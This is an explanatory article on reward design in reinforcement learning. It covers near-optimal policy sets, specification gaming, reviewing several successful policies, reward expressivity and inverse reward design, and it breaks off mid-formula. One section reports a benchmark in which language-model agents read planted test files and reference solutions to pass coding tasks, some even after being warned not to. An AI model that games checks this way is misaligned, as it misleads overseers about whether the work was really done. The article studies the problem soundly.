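# Using differences between successful policies to improve a reward function

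## Rewards, policies and design by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical feedback. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and language models that write code. The program, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, it learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Usually a designer with a task in mind writes the formula for the reward, but the formula often captures only part of the task.

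The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, which includes everything about the past that affects what happens next. For a walking robot, the state might be the angles and speeds of its joints. The agent chooses an *action*, such as a set of motor voltages. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function assigns a number to the step. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. Training searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward over a whole episode, such as one game or one attempt at a job.

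That total is the *return*. Most algorithms discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the second, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one if γ is 0.99, and for almost nothing if γ is 0.9. Most environments and many policies involve chance, so the goal of training is to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

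The *specified reward* is the function the designer wrote and the agent trains on. The *intended task* is what the designer wants done, whether or not the specified reward expresses it. A training algorithm has access only to the specified reward.

### Why one reward has many good policies

It is common to speak of "the" optimal policy for a reward, but there may be several, and there are nearly always many that come close. The *near-optimal set* contains every policy whose return is within a stated margin of the best achievable return. Writing J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and ε for the margin, a policy belongs to the set if

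J(π) ≥ J(best) − ε

In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) work with a set of this kind, which they compare to a person remembering several ways through a forest, including some that are longer than the shortest. If an agent receives a reward of 1 only on reaching the far side, and γ is 0.99, each extra step reduces the return by 1%, so a path five steps longer than the shortest earns about 95% as much. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), which presents a method for finding varied policies, states the margin as a ratio instead of a difference. In the forest example, a ratio of 0.9 would admit every path up to ten steps longer than the shortest. There could be a great many of these, and this reward would not penalize one that runs through somebody's garden.

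The *spread* of the set is the range of behaviours in it, and it depends on the margin. In the DOMiNO experiments on simulated walking bodies, where different near-optimal policies correspond to different gaits, a lower ratio allowed more diversity. A statement about spread therefore means little without the margin. J(best) is usually unknown, so Kumar and colleagues first trained an ordinary agent and used the highest return it reached. A set measured this way depends on what training has found so far, and a higher-scoring policy found later can disqualify earlier members.

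Exact ties arise wherever the reward leaves something out. If it counts only path length, for example, two equally long paths tie, whatever they cross. According to *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), multiple optimal policies for one objective are typically "genuinely different strategies" that visit different states or take different actions. Policies can also look identical throughout training and differ only in new situations, which is a separate problem. Near-ties are even more common, because designers estimate returns from a limited number of episodes, and noise can easily hide a gap of a percent or two.

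Most training algorithms improve a policy by small changes and can stop at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though some quite different policy would do as well or better. Where a run stops depends partly on its *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) describes repeatedly training a system to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and changing only the seed. The resulting policies gave similar amounts of intravenous fluid but differed in their use of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Their estimated values were close, so the estimates gave no grounds for choosing between them.

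However, different seeds do not always lead to equally good policies. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports results from running its training method with 100 seeds on simulated walking tasks. Some seeds led to locally optimal behaviours that never reached high reward. Those policies differ from the successful ones, but they fall outside the near-optimal set and reveal more about the training method than about the reward. Anyone who compares policies to learn about a reward therefore has to check the returns first.

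### Scoring well and failing the task

A *mismatch* occurs when a behaviour scores highly on the specified reward but does not perform the intended task well. *Reward hacking* occurs when an agent exploits a mismatch to score highly on the specified reward while failing the intended task.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The agent was meant to finish the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored more than a boat can by completing the course in the normal way, and on average 20%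 more than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way round the track.

That last figure shows why the choice of margin matters. If the agent's score was close to the best achievable, an average human run earned about 83% of the maximum. A near-optimal set with a ratio of 0.8 would include such a run along with the lagoon loop. A tighter ratio of 0.9 would exclude it, and every policy left in the set might be some version of the loop.

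*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 cases of this general kind. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The article sketches a fuller specification, in which the red block's top face must be above its bottom face and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. *Reward repair* means changing the specified reward in this way to remove a mismatch that somebody has found.

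A reward can fail to match the intended goal even in a simple task. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to write a reward for an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as much time as possible fed, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The optimal policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, because the agent accumulates 0.3 points at every step, even though the ranking of the individual states seems sensible.

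Better algorithms do not remove the problem and may make it worse. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm can find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the specification, whereas a weaker one would miss that exploit and end up closer to what the designer wanted.

Measurements on recent language models suggest that the behaviour is still common. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) uses 89 tasks that an agent carries out at a computer's command line, such as repairing a code repository or recovering a password. Each task has a *verifier*, a program or model that decides whether an output earns reward; here, it is a suite of tests. The researchers put a folder holding the tests and a *reference solution* (one accepted as correct) into each task's file system, and installed monitors that record any access to those files. They then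 ran five models on every task with different instructions. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the model opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
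| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |

The middle column, which shows the runs with a general warning, is probably the most important. Without a warning, a model might reasonably think it may use any file in its working directory. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The general warning removes most of that excuse. It is also the realistic case, because a designer can ask for honest work but cannot name a loophole that nobody has noticed. Every model still opened the files in more than a tenth of its runs, and Gemini did so more often than without a warning. Roth and colleagues treat the rates as a lower bound because their monitors detect only the shortcuts they planted. But the rates include runs in which a model read the files and did not then pass the tests.

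### Write, train, watch, revise

Designers mostly deal with mismatches by trial and error. They write a reward, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does, revise the reward and repeat. Booth and colleagues found that 92% of the 24 practitioners they surveyed worked this way, and all eight groups who described their process for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) used some form of trial and error. Participants in the grid study tried an average of 4.1 different rewards in a one-hour session.

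*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) sets out the aim of this loop as an optimisation problem: choose the reward R that maximises

E[ F( A(R) ) ]

A is the training procedure, which takes a reward and produces a policy. F evaluates that policy on the task, for example by its success rate. E is the expected value over sources of randomness, including training, since the same R can produce different policies with different seeds. A designer who trains once per reward sees only one of the policies that reward could produce.

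Language models now do much of the writing and revising, but the loop is the same. In one round of Eureka, a system of this type, a language model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. Eureka trained a policy on each reward for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the language model a record of how that reward's components had changed during training, which the model used to write a revised version.

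That round produced eight policies, each trained with a different reward. If a policy fails, the reward may be bad or the seed may have been unlucky, and one run isn't enough to tell which. When a policy succeeds, we still don't know what other behaviors would have scored well under the same reward.

A policy can earn a high reward while behaving very differently from what the designer wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, with rewards supplied by the benchmark. Some trained policies scored well on those rewards while flailing wildly. The researchers then scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable reward. A designer who had seen only the flailing might have added a penalty for jerky movement and assumed that this fixed the reward.

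Some teams train several policies on one reward. For *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained robot policies with different seeds and saw substantially different behaviours. In a task of fitting a peg into a hole, some policies turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again, which worked in simulation but was prone to fail on a real robot. The team added random noise to the actions, measured how often each policy still succeeded, and kept the one that did best. Using the differences to pick a policy was sensible, but they might also have shown what the reward left out.

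Approaches to reward repair differ on whether, before revising a reward, a designer should look at several policies that all score well, treat the written reward as a clue to the task, or consult people's preferences between behaviours.

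## The case for inspecting several successful policies

Designers often cannot say in advance what their reward leaves out. Advocates of inspection suggest that, before revising the reward, the designer should look at a small, varied set of policies that all score well on it and identify the unacceptable ones. Objecting to behaviour they can see is probably easier for designers than listing every possible objection beforehand.

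Ghasemi, Scope Crafts and colleagues make this argument in *Multiple Plans are Better than One* (2021) for planning problems in which a person has some objectives that the program lacks, because they are private or too complex to model. A program that optimises only the known objective may do badly on the others. The paper proposes computing a few near-optimal policies that differ from one another and letting the person choose. The person then has "the ultimate control over the behavior", and nobody has to model their preferences first.

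A designer can use the same set of successful policies to choose one policy or to repair the reward function. Picking the best of five policies is enough if that policy will never need retraining. But a designer who expects to train again also has to change the reward function to reflect that choice, or the next run may bring back a behaviour they have already rejected.

### A delivery robot with three routes

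Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a property to the customer's door. It receives +10 on arrival and −0.1 for every step, with no discounting. The shortest route takes 19 steps, 4 of them across a flower bed, and earns 10 − 1.9 = 8.1. Another takes 20 steps, 3 of them through a bedroom, and earns 8.0. The pavement route takes 21 steps and earns 7.9. The designer would accept only the pavement route, but didn't think about flower beds or bedrooms when writing the reward.

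A designer who trains a single policy will probably see the flower-bed route and add a penalty of 0.5 for each step on flowers. This cuts the route's return to 6.1, so the bedroom route now has the highest return. The designer discovers this after another round of training or, if they don't check again, when a customer complains. If they had seen all three routes at the start, they could have added both penalties at once.

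| Route | Steps | Original reward | Flower penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower bed | 19 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Bedroom | 20 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Pavement | 21 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Trial and error reaches the same reward function one round later, so inspection saves little in a case this small. It saves more when many unacceptable behaviours score above the best acceptable one, because each round of trial and error may expose only the highest-scoring one that remains.

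The three returns also show how large the penalties have to be. The flower-bed route's return is 0.2 higher than the pavement route's and the route includes 4 steps on flowers, so any penalty above 0.05 per step brings its return below the pavement route's. For the bedroom, the threshold is about 0.033. A penalty of 0.5 is well above both, but it would not keep the robot off the flowers in every garden. One step on the flower bed lowers the return as much as five ordinary steps, so the robot would take such a step if it saved six others.

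Routes that earn less than 7.9 do not matter for this repair, since a penalty never raises a return. A 25-step route through a neighbour's greenhouse, for example, would earn 7.5 and remain below the pavement route. The designer should therefore make the margin for the near-optimal set wide enough to include an acceptable policy. With a margin of 0.1, the set would contain the flower-bed and bedroom routes, so the designer would see what to forbid but not whether any acceptable route scored nearly as well. In the boat race, the margin would probably have to be wide enough to include an ordinary human run.

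### Which differences matter

Some differences between successful policies are harmless. One policy may keep to the left side of the pavement and another to the right, and a designer who has no reason to prefer either should leave the reward unchanged. Penalising one side would add an unwanted rule and could cause trouble when something blocks the other side. But the choice between the pavement and the flower bed matters, because the designer accepts the pavement and rejects the flower bed.

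Comparing policies does not help the designer find a flaw that they all share. If the robot drops the parcel hard on the doorstep under all three policies, the designer might notice the drop while watching them, but could have noticed it just as well by watching only one.

An automatic measure of difference does not show which differences matter. Two routes on opposite sides of the pavement may share no squares, while the flower-bed route may share most of its squares with one of them. A program that counts shared squares would then rate the harmless difference as larger. Ghasemi and colleagues warn that without a suitable description of behaviour, solutions that differ only trivially can score as highly diverse.

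One partial answer is to record behaviour that the reward omits. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a proposal for documenting reinforcement learning systems, recommends detailed measurements of such behaviour. For the delivery robot, these might include steps on flowers, rooms entered and the force with which the parcel lands. Measuring that force would expose the shared flaw without any comparison between policies, but somebody would first have to think of measuring it.

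Gilbert and colleagues also discuss ablation, in which a designer removes one part of the reward at a time and observes how the learned behaviour changes. This can show that a term has too much influence or that the agent is exploiting it. However, several workable rewards may remain, each reflecting a different view of the job. Ablation is also limited to terms the designer has already written, and the delivery robot's reward had no term for flowers.

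### An older version in operations research

The argument for inspection is older than most work on reinforcement learning. In the late 1970s, operations researchers, who apply mathematical optimisation to planning and management, had the same difficulty with models for public projects. A model might find the cheapest way to build a sewage system but leave out local politics and much of the environmental impact.

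Brill, in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979), criticised building models to obtain "the answer". He argued that adding objectives to a model does not solve the problem as long as something important is missing. The best plan may even be inferior in the model, meaning that another plan does at least as well on every modelled objective and better on at least one. For example, a plan that costs more and pollutes more than its rival could still be the right choice if it spares a neighbourhood that the model does not represent. Similarly, a reward function with a dozen carefully weighted terms may score the best policy below another if it omits something important.

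Brill, Chang and Hopkins argue in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982) that many solutions to a planning model can be nearly equal on the modelled issues but "drastically different" in what people would build. They therefore recommend using the model to produce a few such solutions for analysts and decision makers to examine. They also suggest that these alternatives could help people understand the problem and think of plans that the model had not produced.

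Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, explain a procedure called Hop, Skip, Jump. It begins by finding the cheapest plan, with cost c*. The planner then decides how much extra cost, a, would be tolerable. To find a second plan, the program solves

minimise Σ xₖ over all k in K, subject to cost ≤ c* + a

Each x is a quantity that the plan must set, such as the capacity of a treatment plant, and K contains those that were above zero in the first plan. The program therefore finds a plan that uses as little as possible of whatever the first plan used, while staying within the budget. For a third plan, K grows to include everything that either of the first two plans used. The planner can continue until no new alternatives appear or there are enough to consider.

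Chang and colleagues tried this on a hypothetical region with 15 sources of wastewater, 12 possible sites for treatment plants and 15 possible connecting sewers. The cheapest plan cost $1.917 million a year and had 6 plants and 9 sewers. They allowed the cost to rise by 10% and obtained two more plans, one with 9 plants and 7 sewers for $2.076 million and one with 11 plants and 4 sewers for $2.108 million. The second plan used none of the first plan's sewers. A town that did not want a treatment plant nearby would see a large difference between 6 plants and 11, though the costs differed by less than 10%.

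The alternatives also depend on how the procedure searches. The first two plans had used every possible sewer, so in the third round the program could only try to eliminate sewers altogether, and it built plants at all but one site. Another definition of difference might have led to other plans. The 10% limit was arbitrary too, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge.

*MGA* (Brill, Flach et al., 1990) presents experimental results that support the view that people and computers together make better decisions when the person sees a few different alternatives instead of similar ones. This is a reason to prefer inspecting three dissimilar policies to inspecting three near-copies. But the results concern decisions about plans, and finding fault with a policy by watching it act may be harder.

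### Computing a varied set of policies

Choosing where to build a treatment plant is a single decision, but a policy acts repeatedly, and each action depends on the state its earlier actions led to. Ghasemi and colleagues therefore compare policies by their *occupancy measures*, the long-run share of time each policy spends in each combination of state and action. Two routes through different doors have different occupancy measures even if they are equally long.

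To compare two policies, they calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures, a number between 0 and 1 that is 0 when the two are identical. Their program then searches for a set of k policies that maximises

average reward + λ × average divergence

The first average is over the k policies, and the second is over all pairs of them. The number λ determines how much reward the program will give up for more variety.

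The experiments tested the method on simulated 19-by-19 grids, divided into rooms, with randomly placed doors and obstacles. In the nine-room version, the agent starts in one corner room and receives a reward of 200 for reaching a goal in the opposite corner room. It loses 40 for hitting a wall or obstacle and 1.2 for every other step, and 95% of its moves go in the intended direction. Six combinations of doors lead to the goal without doubling back, so the first experiments used six policies. As λ increased, the policies became much more varied while the average reward fell only slightly. Around λ = 8, the reward began to drop sharply, because in some trials the program could now score higher by including policies that never reached the goal.

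This happens because the formula adds reward and variety together, so a useless policy can score well if it adds enough variety. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) instead makes reward a requirement, maximising diversity only among near-optimal policies. Anyone looking for mismatches needs such a requirement, because a robot that never arrives has failed on the specified reward too.

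Asking for more policies eventually stops helping. In one trial with λ = 8, Ghasemi and colleagues requested eight policies and got two pairs in which both policies went through the same doors. Some repetition was inevitable because there were only six direct combinations of doors. Across trials, the average divergence fell markedly as the set grew. In a simple environment, a designer may therefore see most of the distinct routes in a handful of policies, although a walking robot's behavior can vary in many more ways than that of a robot choosing doors.

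The program took only about 27 seconds on an ordinary laptop to compute two policies for a four-room grid. The method is meant to let a person with unmodelled preferences choose from the set, but the experiments did not include such a person. They therefore did not measure how often a small set would contain the policy that person wanted.

### Treatment policies for clinicians to review

Medicine suits this idea well because a reward for treating patients can hardly include everything a doctor considers. Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, give the example of two policies that perform about equally well, one prescribing several small doses of a drug and the other a single large dose. A clinician who sees both policies and knows that a particular patient would forget the small doses can choose the single large dose, even if the reward doesn't account for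 forgetfulness.

Masood and Doshi-Velez train the policies one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way. Each later policy also earns a bonus for differing from whichever earlier policy it most resembles:

objective = return + α × distance to the most similar earlier policy

The distance between policies compares whole sequences of states and actions, because two neural networks can have very different parameters and still behave alike. Policies may need some pressure to behave differently, since those trained with different seeds alone are likely to end up with one behaviour or very few, according to *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023).

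Masood and Doshi-Velez used records of 9,860 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, all involving low blood pressure. Every half hour, a policy chooses one of six levels of intravenous fluid and one of six levels of vasopressors, for 36 possible actions. They trained four policies and estimated their value at about 9.33, compared with 9.29 for the treatment clinicians had given. For one patient, one policy almost always recommended a low dose of vasopressors with a medium amount of fluid, while two others were more aggressive and gave some weight to medium and high doses of vasopressors. The estimated values provided no basis for choosing among the four policies, so Masood and Doshi-Velez proposed that clinicians review them.

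The estimates do not show that the policies were better than the clinicians. The gap is less than half a percent, and it comes from reweighting the outcomes of past patients, since nobody could try the policies on new ones. For the same reason, the training rewarded policies for giving high probability to the recorded treatments, and the estimates of value came afterwards. All four policies are therefore variations on what doctors already did. This makes them safer to consider but less informative about the reward, because they are unlikely to reveal a flaw that only an unusual treatment would exploit.

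Masood and Doshi-Velez report no review by clinicians, so the example shows only that real records can yield several distinct policies of similar estimated value. A doctor might reject the aggressive policies, which would give the designer a reason to add a penalty for high doses. Or a doctor might consider all four policies reasonable for different patients, in which case the designer might need to add information about the patient instead.

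### When no reward matches the designer's verdict

Even if a designer has looked at the policies and knows which ones are acceptable, it may be impossible to write a reward that agrees with that judgment. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by defining a task as a *set of acceptable policies*. The set can be any non-empty collection of deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state, and every deterministic policy outside the set is unacceptable. They consider only Markov rewards, which depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier.

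A reward can realise such a task in two senses. In the *equal* sense, all acceptable policies earn the same, highest possible return, and every other policy earns less. In the *range* sense, acceptable policies can earn different returns, as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. If a reward realises the task in the range sense, there is some margin at which the near-optimal set contains exactly the acceptable policies, at least among deterministic policies. If the three routes were the only policies, the delivery robot's reward with both penalties would realise its task in the range sense, because any margin below 1.4 would leave only the pavement route in the near-optimal set.

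A task can be realisable in the range sense but not in the equal sense. Suppose the robot passes the front door and then the side door of a house, and can ring or stay silent at each. The state records only which door it has reached. The designer wants the robot to ring at least once. A reward of 1 per ring gives 2 for ringing at both doors, 1 for ringing at only one and 0 for silence. The three acceptable policies all score higher than the unacceptable one, so this reward realises the task in the range sense. No reward can realise it in the equal sense. If ringing only at the front and ringing only at the side were both optimal, then ringing and silence would be equally good at each door, so staying silent at both would also be optimal.

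Now suppose the designer wants exactly one ring. Let ringing earn a at the front door and c at the side door, and let silence earn b at the front door and d at the side door. The acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c. The unacceptable ones, which ring twice or not at all, earn a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of numbers can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting only rescales c and d, so the result still holds.

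This example has the same structure as one from Abel and colleagues, in which an agent with two actions must take a different one in each of two states. They also describe an agent on a grid that may move in any of four directions but must always move in the same one. A reward that depends only on the agent's position and current move cannot make the four acceptable policies better than all others, because whether a move is acceptable depends on how the agent moves elsewhere.

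Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that there is none. For the equal sense, it works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how often it is expected to visit each state, counting later visits for less.
2. Do the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one action.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. A policy's return is the sum of its visits multiplied by the rewards, so the requirements become linear: the acceptable policies must tie, and each neighbouring policy must fall short by some gap.
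4. Use linear programming to find the rewards that make the gap as large as possible.

If the largest gap is above zero, the algorithm returns the rewards that produce it. Otherwise, no Markov reward realises the task in the equal sense. For the robot that should ring exactly once, the neighbouring policies are to ring twice and to not ring at all, and the largest gap is zero. In a finite environment, the algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

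To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could realise. Rewards could realise more sets in the range sense than in the equal sense, and fewer sets when the acceptable policies differed from one another in more of their actions. A designer who inspects several very different behaviours and approves of them may therefore find that no single reward ranks them all above the bad ones.

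Training produces one policy at a time, so a designer may need only one acceptable policy. If the robot earns 1 for ringing at the front door and 1 for silence at the side door, the best policy rings exactly once. This reward still contains mismatches, because it gives the other acceptable policy 0 and the two unacceptable ones 1 each. An agent that learns the optimal policy will nevertheless behave well. However, training could stop slightly short of the optimum and settle on a policy that rings twice.

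Abel and colleagues also trained an agent on a reward from their algorithm. The environment was a small grid with a goal and a fire, in which the agent sometimes slips sideways. They specified two acceptable policies, both extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent steers in a safe direction and relies on a slip to carry it forward. With the new reward, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a slightly different one on average, because that reward did not capture how careful the designer wanted the agent to be.

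However, the algorithm needs a complete list of acceptable policies and an exact description of the environment. Even a 19-by-19 grid with five actions has 5³⁶¹ deterministic policies, a number with more than 250 digits. In practice, a designer judges a few policies and has to generalise, for instance from one trampled flower bed to a rule about flowers. The rule may also fail in other environments. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer who repairs a reward for one house should check it again in the next.

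Some mismatches can be fixed only by changing what the state contains. For example, if the robot's sensors report that it is at a door but not whether it is the front or side door, every deterministic policy rings at both doors or at neither, and no reward can train the robot to ring exactly once. If the state also records whether the robot has already rung, a reward of 1 for the first ring and −1 for the second makes ringing exactly once the best policy.

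The designer's wish in this example concerns a whole episode. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes designers' goals in general this way, as preferences between possible histories of what the designer observes. A reward that depended on the entire history could cover many more wishes, but Abel and colleagues point out that the number of possible histories becomes unmanageable as they get longer. Adding a single fact to the state, such as whether the bell has rung, only doubles the number of states. A designer who has watched one policy ring the bell twice and another not ring it at all has a good chance of working out which fact to add.

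## The case for treating the written reward as evidence

Inspection requires the designer to find each flaw by observing the agent's behaviour, and designers can't observe behaviour in environments they haven't thought of. On a rival view, the agent should treat the specified reward as evidence of what the designer wants, work out which other objectives fit that evidence, and stay uncertain about which is right.

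*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) illustrates the idea with an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so her reward covers only those. After deployment, the robot comes across lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight in. But Alice's training environment contained no lava, so a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there. A robot that knows where Alice tested her reward therefore has no grounds to conclude that she is indifferent to lava.

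### From one reward to many possible objectives

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe behaviour by its *features*, which are measurable quantities such as the number of steps on grass. They consider only rewards that are weighted sums of features. The designer writes a reward with weights v. The *true objective*, a reward that would express the intended task, has weights w that the robot doesn't know. The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true objective:

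P(v | w) = exp(β w·φᵥ) / Z(w)

Here φᵥ is the average features of the robot's behaviour in the training environment when it follows reward v, so w·φᵥ is the value of that behaviour under the true objective. β describes how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 the designer picks a reward at random, and at a very high β almost always picks one of the best.

Bayes' rule turns this around, giving the probability of each possible objective once the robot has seen the written reward:

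P(w | v) ∝ P(v | w) × P(w)

P(w) is the *prior*, the probability of the objective before the designer wrote anything. The result, P(w | v), is the *posterior*.

Suppose the designer tests the delivery robot at a property with no flower beds, where a 21-step route follows the pavement and a 19-step shortcut includes 4 steps on a lawn. The designer writes a reward with a penalty of 0.5 for each step on the lawn and none for flowers, and the robot takes the pavement. The true objective may include this lawn penalty, a similar flower penalty, both, or neither. The robot initially considers these four candidates equally likely, and the designer could have written any of them as the reward.

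The pavement is worth 7.9 whether or not the designer cares about the lawn, while the shortcut is worth 6.1 if the designer cares and 8.1 if not. The probability that the lawn matters rises from 50% to 66% with β = 1, and to 79% with β = 5. It doesn't rise further because a designer who is indifferent to the lawn would lose only 0.2 by penalising it, so that mistake is easy to make. The probability that flowers matter stays at exactly 50%, since a flower penalty would have changed nothing at this property.

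### The normalising problem

Z(w) makes the probabilities of all the rewards the designer could have written add up to 1:

Z(w) = Σ exp(β w·φᵤ), summed over every possible reward u

With four possible rewards and two routes, this is simple arithmetic. In general there may be infinitely many rewards, and finding φᵤ for each one requires solving a planning problem. The robot also needs a separate Z(w) for every candidate objective.

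Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first draws a limited sample of rewards, works out the behaviour each produces, and sums over the sampled rewards. Adding the candidate objective to the sample improved the results. The second replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over *trajectories*, the paths the robot could take through the environment. This amounts to pretending that the robot has watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces, so it can use inverse reinforcement learning, an older family of methods that infer a reward from demonstrations.

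### Planning for the worst plausible objective

If a robot with a posterior maximises the average return over all the candidates, it behaves as though the average weights were certainly correct. Suppose the delivery robot reaches a property with the flower-bed route from before, and assigns a 5% probability to flowers mattering. The average return is 8.0 for that route and 7.9 for the pavement, so the robot tramples the flowers.

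Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose return is highest under the least favourable weights in the sample. In the worst case the flower-bed route earns 6.1, so the delivery robot keeps to the pavement. They also tried choosing the least favourable weights separately at each step, which is more pessimistic but was substantially more reliable in a preliminary comparison. They suspect this is because a single sampled set of weights no longer has to contain the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

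Worst-case planning also needs a zero point, because adding the same constant to every option's features can change which option looks safest. The same change makes no difference to a robot that maximises average return. If one option scores zero under all weights, a worst-case planner will choose it unless the alternative is better under every set of weights in the sample. The average features from the training environment worked best of three possible zero points. With this zero point, the robot falls back on behaviour like what the designer saw.

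The main experiment used a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, and compared robots that used each approximation with one that took the reward literally.

In the two easier versions, the robot could sense terrain types directly. In one, its lava indicator had never been active in training. In the other, it had two sensors that gave matching readings throughout training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. This second version modeled reward hacking, in which a measure tracks success in training and then stops tracking it. Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in both versions.

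In the two harder versions, the robot had no indicator for lava, and each square produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted a reward directly to the 50 numbers, the results were about as good as in the easier versions. When they first used a classifier to label every square as target, dirt or grass, all the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier could label lava as a target.

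The experiments used small environments and no human participants. The caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids whatever its designer never tested will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that asking the designer further questions will be important.

### A separate reward for each environment

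Designers usually tune one reward until it works in all their training environments, and a change that fixes one environment can break another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a different reward for each environment. They then combine the rewards by multiplying the likelihoods:

P(w | v₁, …, vₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(v₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(vₙ | w, Mₙ)

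Here vᵢ is the reward the designer wrote for environment Mᵢ. The robot learns about lawns from a reward written for a property with a lawn, and about flowers from one written for a property with flower beds. It then plans with the average of the posterior, so this method lacks the caution of worst-case planning.

Ratner and colleagues tested this *independent reward design* with 30 people on a grid world and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move near a table, a vase and a person. Participants took 51.4% less time on average than when they wrote one reward for all the environments, and they rated the process 84.6% higher for ease of use. *Regret*, which is how far the robot's return under the true objective falls short of the best possible, was 69.8% lower in new environments. Independent design still did better when the researchers also treated the single reward as evidence,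 so the gain did not come from the inference alone.

However, the researchers showed participants the desired trajectory and asked for a reward that would produce it, so participants did not have to decide what they wanted or notice that something was missing. Turning a known behaviour into numbers is only part of a designer's job, and the studies show that people can do this part more easily one environment at a time.

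In further grid-world studies, independent design reduced time by 25.7% and regret by 43.6% on average, but the benefit also varied with the environments. It was largest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With all five present, the designer had to weigh all of them at once under either method, and with only two, the trade-off was easy either way.

In the same studies, Ratner and colleagues measured the *feasible set*, which contains every reward that produces the desired trajectory in a given environment. It is the converse of the near-optimal set, with many rewards for one behaviour. When the feasible set was large, participants finished faster because more answers were correct. But regret in new environments was higher, because each correct answer gave less information about the true objective.

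### Choosing the next environment to show the designer

If some environments reveal more than others, a program can look for the revealing ones. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the robot propose an environment, ask the designer for a reward that works there, update the posterior and repeat. The robot chooses the environment M with the largest expected information gain:

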